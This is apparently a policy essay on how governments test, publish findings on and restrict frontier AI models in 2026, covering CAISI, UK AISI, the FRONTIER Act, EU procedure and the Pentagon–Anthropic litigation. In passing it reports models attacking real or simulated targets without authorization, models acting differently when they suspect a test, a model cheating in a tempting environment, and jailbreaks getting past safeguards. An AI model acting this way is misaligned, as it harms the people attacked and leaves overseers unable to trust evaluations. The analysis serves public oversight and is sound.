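On June 9, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo, and named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the directive. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been partly a dispute over who should do that work.

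The publicly reported reason was security. According to the Journal, the directive came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the paper only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort." The concern is reasonable up to a point. Criminals can use a report that ranks models by their skill at writing attacks to choose one, and a description of how evaluators got past a safeguard could help them do the same.

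Critics replied that secrecy also harms security. In a post that Marcus (2026) shared, the policy researcher Janet Egan welcomed the involvement of national security agencies but argued that hiding CAISI's evaluations "just means fewer eyes on the science." Outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a test they have never seen, and companies deciding which model to install lose advice from a source that has no product to sell.

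The first question from Congress came on June 26, when Budd (2026), a senator from the president's Republican Party, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." Budd supported the NSA's new role but argued that publishing findings helps later researchers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

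The halt was only partial. According to CAISI (2026), the GLM-5.2 report appeared on July 17 and the Kimi K3 report on July 23. The GLM-5.2 report counts against the security argument because it includes scores for American models. An early version of Mythos earned 57% of the available points on the exploit benchmark, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. So five weeks after the reported halt, the government itself published how far ahead Mythos was at writing attacks. If totals like these are safe to publish in a report on a Chinese model, they are probably safe in a report on an American one. The security argument is much stronger for prompts, transcripts and unrepaired flaws, which a report can leave out.

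In a letter on August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to explain specifically why CAISI's reports were blocked. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, which its latest evaluations did not cover, and requested answers by September 1. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the White House had not responded to specific questions about CAISI.

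The same report said CAISI had "stopped publishing its research," which is too broad. By early December, NIST had also listed an item on the newer Chinese model GLM-5.3, guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, open for comment until February 22, 2027. The list includes no report since June devoted to an American model. A hospital in Ohio can therefore read the federal government's findings on GLM-5.2, but it gets at most a few comparison scores for the Claude or GPT model it is more likely to buy.

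### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes evaluations of named American models, even when the results are unflattering. In spring 2026, it published reports on the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September, it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It also releases much of its testing software, so other laboratories can run similar tests.

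UK AISI's October investigation of its own testing incident is an example of the institute's best published work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July test as a simulation and reran it to find out why the model had attacked a real software project. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for believing so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

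UK AISI published a short account for general readers and a technical paper with named authors. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other developers' models, so the report does not give the impression that Anthropic's was the only one. The main reason for caution is that UK AISI had an interest in blaming the model, because its own test was partly at fault in the incident it was investigating. Anthropic had the opposite interest, so it helps to have accounts from both organisations.

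UK AISI does not appear to publish a list of every model it tests, so readers cannot tell how many findings stay private or whether those are the worst ones. It could publish a register with the model, test dates and subject of each evaluation, so that readers could at least see when a report is missing. If a developer's plans were secret, UK AISI could add the model's name after release.

### Redactions under the FRONTIER Act

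The FRONTIER Act would make two kinds of public document compulsory in the United States, according to its sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report by the time it launches a new or substantially modified model, covering the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Large developers would also publish a redacted report of their annual compliance audit and send it to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that opt in.

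Developers could redact a transparency report to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each ground is defensible, but together they could cover almost anything in a safety report. "Risk-prevention mechanisms" is the broadest because it includes a model's safeguards, which readers most want to know about. The summary lists no separate grounds for the audit report.

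A reader could use these documents to confirm that an audit took place and learn its conclusion, but probably not to check whether that conclusion is right. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's protections against cyber misuse meet the company's own policy, and the company blacks out the tests, the scores and the description of the protections. The reader then has to trust the auditor, whom the company chose. A company may also publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, too late for outsiders to raise a problem before release.

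The summary does not mention any duty to explain a redaction, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, imposes one. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors name SB 53 among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets, so a federal law meant to increase transparency could weaken this protection.

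Congress could copy the California rule and have the licensed auditors (IVOs) check redactions, since they would already have access to a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. An IVO could certify in each published report that every redaction fits a permitted ground and that the missing text does not contradict the public conclusion. Readers still could not repeat the work, but somebody other than the developer would have compared the redacted and unredacted versions. Smaller frontier developers have no IVO, so the Under Secretary's office would have to make that comparison for a sample of their reports.

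### What a pass does not show

Even a full report of a favorable result covers only the attempts that evaluators made. If they see no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate *p* could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. This bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the failure rate at which a model would still pass all *n* attempts 5% of the time. After 300 attempts without a failure, the model might still fail 1% of the time, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if users made 100,000 similar requests daily.

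A result also becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do over time, as users connect the model to better tools or let it work for longer. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the simulated company network within a limit of 100 million tokens, and someone willing to pay for more might do better. A report should therefore show, if possible, whether scores were still rising when the evaluators stopped.

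Safeguards get weaker as attackers learn. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute* said that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But the testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Two months later, the institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The December figures were correct, but a buyer who relied on them in March would have been too optimistic.

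The newest difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without changing what it does. Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audit, where an investigator examined the model's internal activity and an AI judge scored the evidence. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

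A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice describes it as tentative, but evaluators could easily repeat it on a larger scale. They should add or remove such cues at random and publish both rates.

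Good behavior in a test that the model has recognized is therefore weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, but bad behavior in such a test is still strong evidence of bad behavior elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing bad behavior because the model thought nobody was real, since Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when it attacked real people.

A careful report would avoid the word "safe." It could state, for example, that evaluators spent 400 hours on a named version with its safeguards on, found no universal jailbreak by June 1, and will test again after six months or any major update.

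### Whom the public trusts to test AI

Surveys suggest that Americans would rather have outsiders test AI. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 US adults who should conduct safety tests and evaluations of AI, and let them choose more than one answer. Of the respondents, 72% chose independent experts, fewer than half chose the government, and fewer still chose the companies themselves. The survey predates the events of 2026, which could have raised or lowered opinion of the government.

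A more recent Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of Americans do not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91% want the country to establish safety guardrails, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Those answers fit the Gallup result but do not show whom people would trust to test a model, since someone can distrust both AI company leaders and federal officials.

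The survey's wording probably matters a good deal. "Independent experts" sounds appealing, and many people who chose it may not have pictured an auditor that the developer picks and pays, which the FRONTIER Act would allow. A more useful survey would describe real arrangements, including who pays and who can stop publication, and randomly vary those details between respondents.

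## Deciding, giving reasons and hearing appeals

Whoever does the testing, an official has to decide what a bad result means for the model. The official may issue a restriction order, which is a binding order that suspends or limits the model's development, use or release. If so, the developer will want to know why the official issued it, how to get it lifted and who else can review the decision.

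### The steps of a fair decision

Suppose evaluators find that a model takes over a simulated company network in 31 of 100 attempts, and the published threshold is 20. A fair decision to restrict it would have seven steps:

1. The government tells the developer which criterion the model has crossed and what restriction it is considering.
2. The developer gets the evidence, including the scores, the test conditions and enough of the records to check them. If the test questions have to stay secret, an outside expert can examine them on the developer's behalf.
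3. The developer can show that the test was faulty, or fix the problem and ask for a new test.
4. The deciding official gives written reasons that answer the developer's arguments and state what would end the restriction.
5. The restriction ends on a fixed date unless the government justifies it again.
6. If the developer asks, someone who took no part in the decision reviews it.
7. The developer can then go to court.

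Written reasons probably do the most good for the least effort. An official who has to explain why 31 successes justify a ban may notice that the evidence supports something milder, and a judge can't review a decision without knowing its basis. The time limit matters because it makes officials act if they want to keep an order in force. Without one, the order stays in place until the developer persuades the government to lift it.

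Decisions, reasons and appeals all have to come quickly, because a developer that wins its appeal after six months has already lost most of the time its model would have spent at the frontier.

### When there is no time for a hearing

Some dangers require action before all seven steps can be completed. American law has long let officials act first and hear the other side later. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), a case about 47 barrels of poultry, the Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing. The owner could sue afterward and recover the value if the food had been sound.

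A provisional order applies the same idea to AI. The government restricts the model immediately on preliminary evidence, and the order expires soon unless a fuller process confirms it. This is fair only if, in practice, the order is short and the hearing takes place. For comparison, a temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side expires within 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once.

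*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes giving a statutory agency 72 hours to check a credible report of an acute threat from AI, after which it could issue a temporary order. The agency would have to give the developer a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards might justify restricting access.

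Seventy-two hours is very little time to evaluate a frontier model, but Rasser's agency would only be checking a specific claim against tests it had already run. In June, that would have meant repeating Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 and giving the same tasks to other models, which seems feasible in three days. However, a truly dangerous model would stay available in the meantime, so the agency would probably need a way to act within hours in the worst cases.

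### Contesting an export control directive today

The government had no such procedure in June. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control authority "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had." Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a new license requirement on one company. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the government does not publish these letters and that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control chip exports to China.

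A developer that receives such a letter can apply for a license, but the regulations give the government up to 90 days to resolve an application. The developer can also appeal within 45 days to the under secretary who runs the export control bureau, but the letter stays in effect during the appeal. This procedure may not cover a letter that the Commerce Secretary signed himself, as Lutnick did in June. If it does, the under secretary would be reviewing a superior's decision.

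Challenging Commerce in court is harder than challenging most agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, someone harmed by an agency's final decision can normally ask a judge to set it aside as arbitrary or contrary to law. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's work under it from most of that law, including the parts on public comment and judicial review. A developer therefore can't win just by showing that Commerce had weak evidence or gave no reasons.

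The only claims left to the developer are that the directive violates the Constitution or that Commerce acted entirely outside its legal powers. The second claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a Commerce blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, and refused to suspend the listing.

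Anthropic would have had good arguments under the ordinary standard. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that the diversion rule is tied to specific countries, while the directive covered every foreign person. It also notes that three Commerce advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power.

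Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to reply that access to a model amounts to a release of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. The essay doubts this, since export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein views the government's case more favorably and calls its legal framework at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. The more unsettled the law is, the harder it is to prove that Commerce broke a clear prohibition. Commerce's interim-controls ground may be weaker, because the statute provides for an interagency process with public comment to identify technologies for such controls, and Kessler told Congress that no interagency review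 had taken place.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US on June 23, but no judge decided the case. Its complaint claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

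The government can often end such a case by withdrawing the restriction. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), a dispute over export rules for files used to 3-D print guns, the government argued that the claims were moot because the agency no longer regulated the files. Courts make an exception to mootness for disputes that are likely to recur but always end too soon for a ruling. An 18-day directive is short enough, but the company would also have to show that it could reasonably expect the same treatment again.

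A developer has even less to challenge under Executive Order 14409, which rules out any right to enforce it in court. That clause doesn't protect officials from claims under other laws. But Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order doesn't specify what happens to companies that don't take part. A company that delays a launch because officials asked it to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, would have trouble identifying a decision for a judge to review.

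### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvised process with an emergency power written for AI. Section 8 of the July text on Rep. Trahan's website lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," even if the developer has broken no rule. The order can cover development and internal use as well as release. It can also be narrow, for example applying only to certain users or only until the developer adds a particular safeguard. By default, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

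The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip all three if the danger is too close to allow them, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterward offer the chance to fix the problem. The order must describe the source of the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any fix that would work. It expires after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another one on essentially the same facts.

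A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift either kind of order once its conditions are met or the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift one.

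The developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer all the information behind the order, and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. This is a big improvement on the June letter, although "adequate" is undefined and may be a low standard. The hearing is also not independent, because the Secretary either conducts it or chooses the hearing officer. The developer may not get a reviewer who had no part in the original decision until the case reaches court.

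The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would have exclusive jurisdiction, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The main weakness is that no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary shuts a model down for 45 days and then lets the order lapse without issuing a final one, it seems no court could ever rule on whether the shutdown was lawful. The only exception is for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the two courts but does not mention this bar. Congress could fix this by letting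 the court review any provisional order after 14 days, including one that has ended.

Two other provisions could have perverse effects. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published. If the department has published none, this duty does not apply, which gives it a reason not to publish any. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, though Congress would receive a copy of each provisional order within three days.

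Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official imposed such a restriction without following the section. But an official could give another reason for a restriction. Lutnick's June letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary might argue that such a letter falls outside section 8.

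### The Fable 5 directive under section 8

The table shows how the directive's 18 days in force might have gone under section 8. It assumes that Lutnick issued a provisional order without notice on the first day, and that Anthropic asked the next day for a hearing and for the order to be lifted.

| Date | What happened | Under section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 (day 0) | Letter arrives at 5:21 p.m. | Order takes effect, with a description of the danger, the conditions for lifting it and the reason for skipping notice |
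| June 15 (day 3) | Talks in Washington | Four congressional committees have the order and its preliminary basis |
| June 22 (day 10) | Controls in force | Last day to request a hearing |
| June 26 (day 14) | Mythos 5 returns to named organizations | Secretary publishes the partial lifting with reasons |
| June 27 (day 15) | Fable 5 still offline | Answer due on the request to lift the order |
| June 30 (day 18) | Commerce withdraws the controls | Secretary publishes the full lifting with reasons |
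| July 13 (day 31) | Both models available | Hearing decision due |
| July 20 (day 38) | Both models available | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| October 18 | Both models available | Latest end of a final order issued on July 20, without renewal |

Lutnick would first have had to determine that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 posed a present or impending risk of a catastrophe on the scale the bill specifies, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident. He should have failed that test if, as Anthropic says, the jailbreak only let the model find minor flaws that other models could also find, but he might have passed it if the jailbreak unlocked the model's full hacking ability. A provisional order would not have required a technical assessment, so he could probably have acted on June 12 either way.

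Anthropic would mostly have gained information, since it would have known from the first evening what danger the government saw and what would end the order. The public would have learned by June 30 why Commerce changed its mind. According to the actual letter to Anthropic, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a license was "no longer required."

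Section 8 would not necessarily have been faster. The hearing decision would not have been due until almost two weeks after the real controls ended, so the 14-day deadline on requests to lift the order would have been more useful. Access to the courts would have been worse in one respect. Legion was able to file its lawsuit on June 23, but under section 8 the court would have had no jurisdiction over most of Legion's claims until a final order was issued, and none would have been.

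### Film censorship and the First Amendment

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem of delay in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, and Maryland convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Court reversed the conviction and set out three safeguards for any system that requires permission before showing a film:

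- The censor must prove that the film is not protected speech.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it. Until a judge rules, any restraint may only preserve the status quo.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Section 8 only partly meets this standard. The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing, but in court the developer has to show that the order is unlawful. The developer also has to start the lawsuit, whereas *Freedman* put that duty on the censor because many people will give up rather than sue. This matters less for frontier developers, which can afford lawyers, than it did for small movie theaters. The wait of up to 45 days before any court can review the order is harder to defend. The June directive offered none of the three safeguards.

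*Freedman* binds the government only if releasing a model is protected speech, and lawyers disagree about that. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the export licensing rules for it lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The decision is not binding because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials," a category Congress exempted from certain economic sanctions partly to protect the free exchange of ideas.

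On the other side, nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn what its developer thinks, whereas people do read source code. A model can also break into a computer, which looks more like conduct than speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if releasing a model is speech, the Supreme Court ruled in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that permit systems that don't consider the content of speech don't need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. The government would argue that it restricts models because of what they can do, not because of any idea they express.

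The claim seems strongest for a researcher who publishes weights along with a paper, and weakest for a company that sells remote access to a tool for finding software flaws. A developer would have a much easier case against an order that targeted a model for its political answers. Congress could write *Freedman*'s safeguards into section 8 without waiting for the courts to decide whether the Constitution requires them.

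### The European procedure

The EU already has detailed rules in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026. Articles 5 to 9 mainly govern cases that may end in a fine, but they also let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

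Unlike section 8, Article 5 also requires initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. This protects companies that followed the rules, but it could also leave the Commission unable to use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had fully complied. Article 5 sets no end date for interim measures and does not mention a hearing beforehand. But the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard, and under general EU law the developer can immediately ask the EU courts to suspend the order. In 2001, the president of what is now the EU's General Court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health in a competition case. A European developer would therefore have access to a court from the first day but no fixed end date, while an American developer under section 8 would have a fixed end date but no access to a court from the first day.

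In an ordinary case, the European Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written response. The response can run to 50 pages plus annexes, and the developer can request more time. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which may be a loss in a technical dispute where ten minutes of questions could clear up a misunderstanding.

The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the developer hires can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they can't reveal the contents to the developer. Even they can't see internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel.

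This is a sensible way to handle secret test questions or a rival's data, and American law could copy it. But the developer's own engineers, who know the model best, can't examine some of the evidence. An outside expert who finds a strange result in a test log can't show it to the engineer who could explain it. The experts have one week to ask the Commission for a version they can share, which is little time for a large file.

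Article 9 protects the companies that supplied the documents. The Commission can make them justify each claim of confidentiality, and if it decides to disclose something anyway, they have a week to object. It can then overrule them by a formal decision, but it must give its reasons and wait at least another week before disclosure. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it has to close the case by a formal decision, so a developer is not left under suspicion indefinitely.

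The Commission investigates, accuses and decides, so the first independent review comes from the courts. Under the AI Act, the Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over the Commission's fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. It can therefore correct a fine that is too high without sending the case back, but a developer that appeals also risks paying more. The EU courts can annul other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, but can't replace them with new ones.

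### Who can appeal a wrongful clearance

These procedures mainly protect a developer from a government that is too strict. If the government is too lenient, customers, rivals and the victims of attacks suffer, and they usually have nowhere to appeal. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would often have no decision to appeal either, because a model stays on the market when the Secretary does nothing. As the online post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, private auditors must refer imminent dangers to the Secretary, but only about five companies would have such an auditor, and nothing obliges the Secretary to act on a report.

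US courts are reluctant to hear complaints that a regulator was too lenient. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it rejected doctors' challenge to the agency's looser rules for an abortion drug because they had not shown that the rules injured them. A hospital that fears criminals will use a newly cleared model to attack it would probably meet the same objection. A rival developer might more easily show an injury, such as lost sales, but a court could answer that Congress wrote the safety law to protect the public, not competitors.

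In the EU, a company that builds products on someone else's model can file a complaint with the AI Office. If that complaint leads to a formal case, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing it. Ordinary users and potential victims have no such right under the regulation. Outsiders who want to challenge a decision in the EU courts generally have to show that it affects them directly and individually.

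This imbalance may gradually lead reviewers to clear doubtful cases, if they expect a lawsuit whenever they restrict a model and never when they clear one. Giving everyone a right to sue would go too far, because companies could use lawsuits to delay their rivals' launches.

A right to ask for a new review would be more practical. The EU regulation already lists good grounds for the Commission to reopen a closed case, such as false or incomplete information or a significant change in the model's risks. A review body could accept requests on those grounds from qualified evaluators, state attorneys general and operators of critical infrastructure, if they submitted evidence that others could check. An official who had not worked on the original clearance would answer in writing within 30 days. The model would stay on sale in the meantime unless the evidence justified a provisional order.

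Amazon's warning about Fable 5 was in effect a private appeal of this kind. A formal procedure would have required Amazon to put its evidence in writing and given Anthropic a chance to answer before Lutnick sent his letter.

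## Keeping review from becoming a tool of political pressure

An appeal can correct an honest mistake, but it works less well when officials cite safety to justify a decision they made for another reason. A government that can delay a model's release or choose its first users has great power over the developer, and could use it to punish a critic, help a friend or change what the model tells people.

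### Five forms of pressure and how to recognize them

Officials can enforce a genuine rule against one company and ignore the same conduct by others. The best evidence of selective enforcement is a comparison of how they treat similar models. If officials restrict a model that scored 62% on a hacking test but not a rival that scored 65% under the same conditions, they should publicly explain why. After the June directive against Fable 5, Anthropic said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Deseret News, 2026). If every company would fail a standard, officials can choose which ones to enforce it against. But a single case proves little, because every rule has a first target and a regulator with a small staff can't pursue every company at once. Whether the next similar model gets the same treatment is stronger evidence.

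Officials can delay a review without any formal rule by not giving the developer an answer. When a delay is honest, there are usually records of evaluators asking for more runs, and the review ends soon after the tests do. A delay is more suspicious if the tests finished a month ago and nobody can explain why the review is still open. Comparing waiting times across reviews can also help detect political pressure. Suppose a body has reviewed ten models, three of them from a company that has criticized the government. If the order of waiting times were random, the chance that those three waited longest would be 1 in 120. But they might also have been the three most capable models and taken longer to test, so the comparison has to be between similar models.

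Early access is a reward that officials can give or withhold. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the second Trump administration often governs by controlling access to something companies need and using it to reward allies and punish opponents. It points out that the law firm A&O Shearman found no criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" under Executive Order 14409, and advised companies to approach the agencies early to position themselves. The advice was sensible, but companies that follow it may start seeking officials' favor before anyone has threatened them. An honest selection would favor organizations that run the software a model could attack and can keep the model secure. If a hospital chain with a good security record loses its place a week after its chief executive criticizes the president, officials should have to produce a reason they wrote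 down before the criticism.

Officials can also ask a developer to change what its model says. A request to stop giving voters the wrong polling date concerns accuracy, while a request to stop calling a policy a failure concerns a viewpoint. Evaluators can look for the effects of such requests by giving a model matched prompts, such as a request for a satirical poem about the leader of each party. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, made a similar comparison between countries in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It asked ten commercial models for politically critical material, such as protest flyers. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive rules, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political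 speech*. The gap does not show that any government asked for the refusals, because developers may be avoiding legal trouble or the models may have learned from censored text.

Threats made through contracts are the hardest to judge. Any customer may walk away from terms it dislikes, so a lost contract is weak evidence of pressure. Better evidence would be a penalty that affects business unrelated to the contract, official reasons that cite the company's public statements, or a security finding first made during the dispute. A federal judge found all of these in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An appeals court then considered the same events and upheld the Pentagon's action.

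### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most detailed account of the dispute is in the August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025, the Pentagon (now also officially called the Department of War) asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

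On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, justified in a four-page memorandum. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only intelligence agencies' contracts.

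The government's case is stronger than the social media posts suggest. A military that builds a model into its systems needs to know it will carry out lawful orders. Anthropic trains its own principles into Claude, so Claude itself could refuse in the middle of an operation, and nobody can fully predict when. According to the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas.

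Anthropic has already drawn two red lines and could draw more. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines." Ending the Pentagon's own contract would not have removed that risk, because defense contractors also build Claude into what they sell to the military. There is also a democratic argument that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not a software supplier, should decide how the country fights, within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that courts may review national security claims but argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

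The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated the supply chain statute. Uncontradicted evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. One incident the government cited, in which Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), involved the ordinary commercial version.

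That left a loss of trust, which the memorandum attributed partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin also noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply chain risk before March 2. On March 4, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor, but held that the wider penalties were illegal.

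On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because the courts were applying different statutes. Lin considered 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court reviewed a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which refers to "any person" and covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. The majority read that law to mean that a supplier can be a risk without being an enemy. The majority also found that the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

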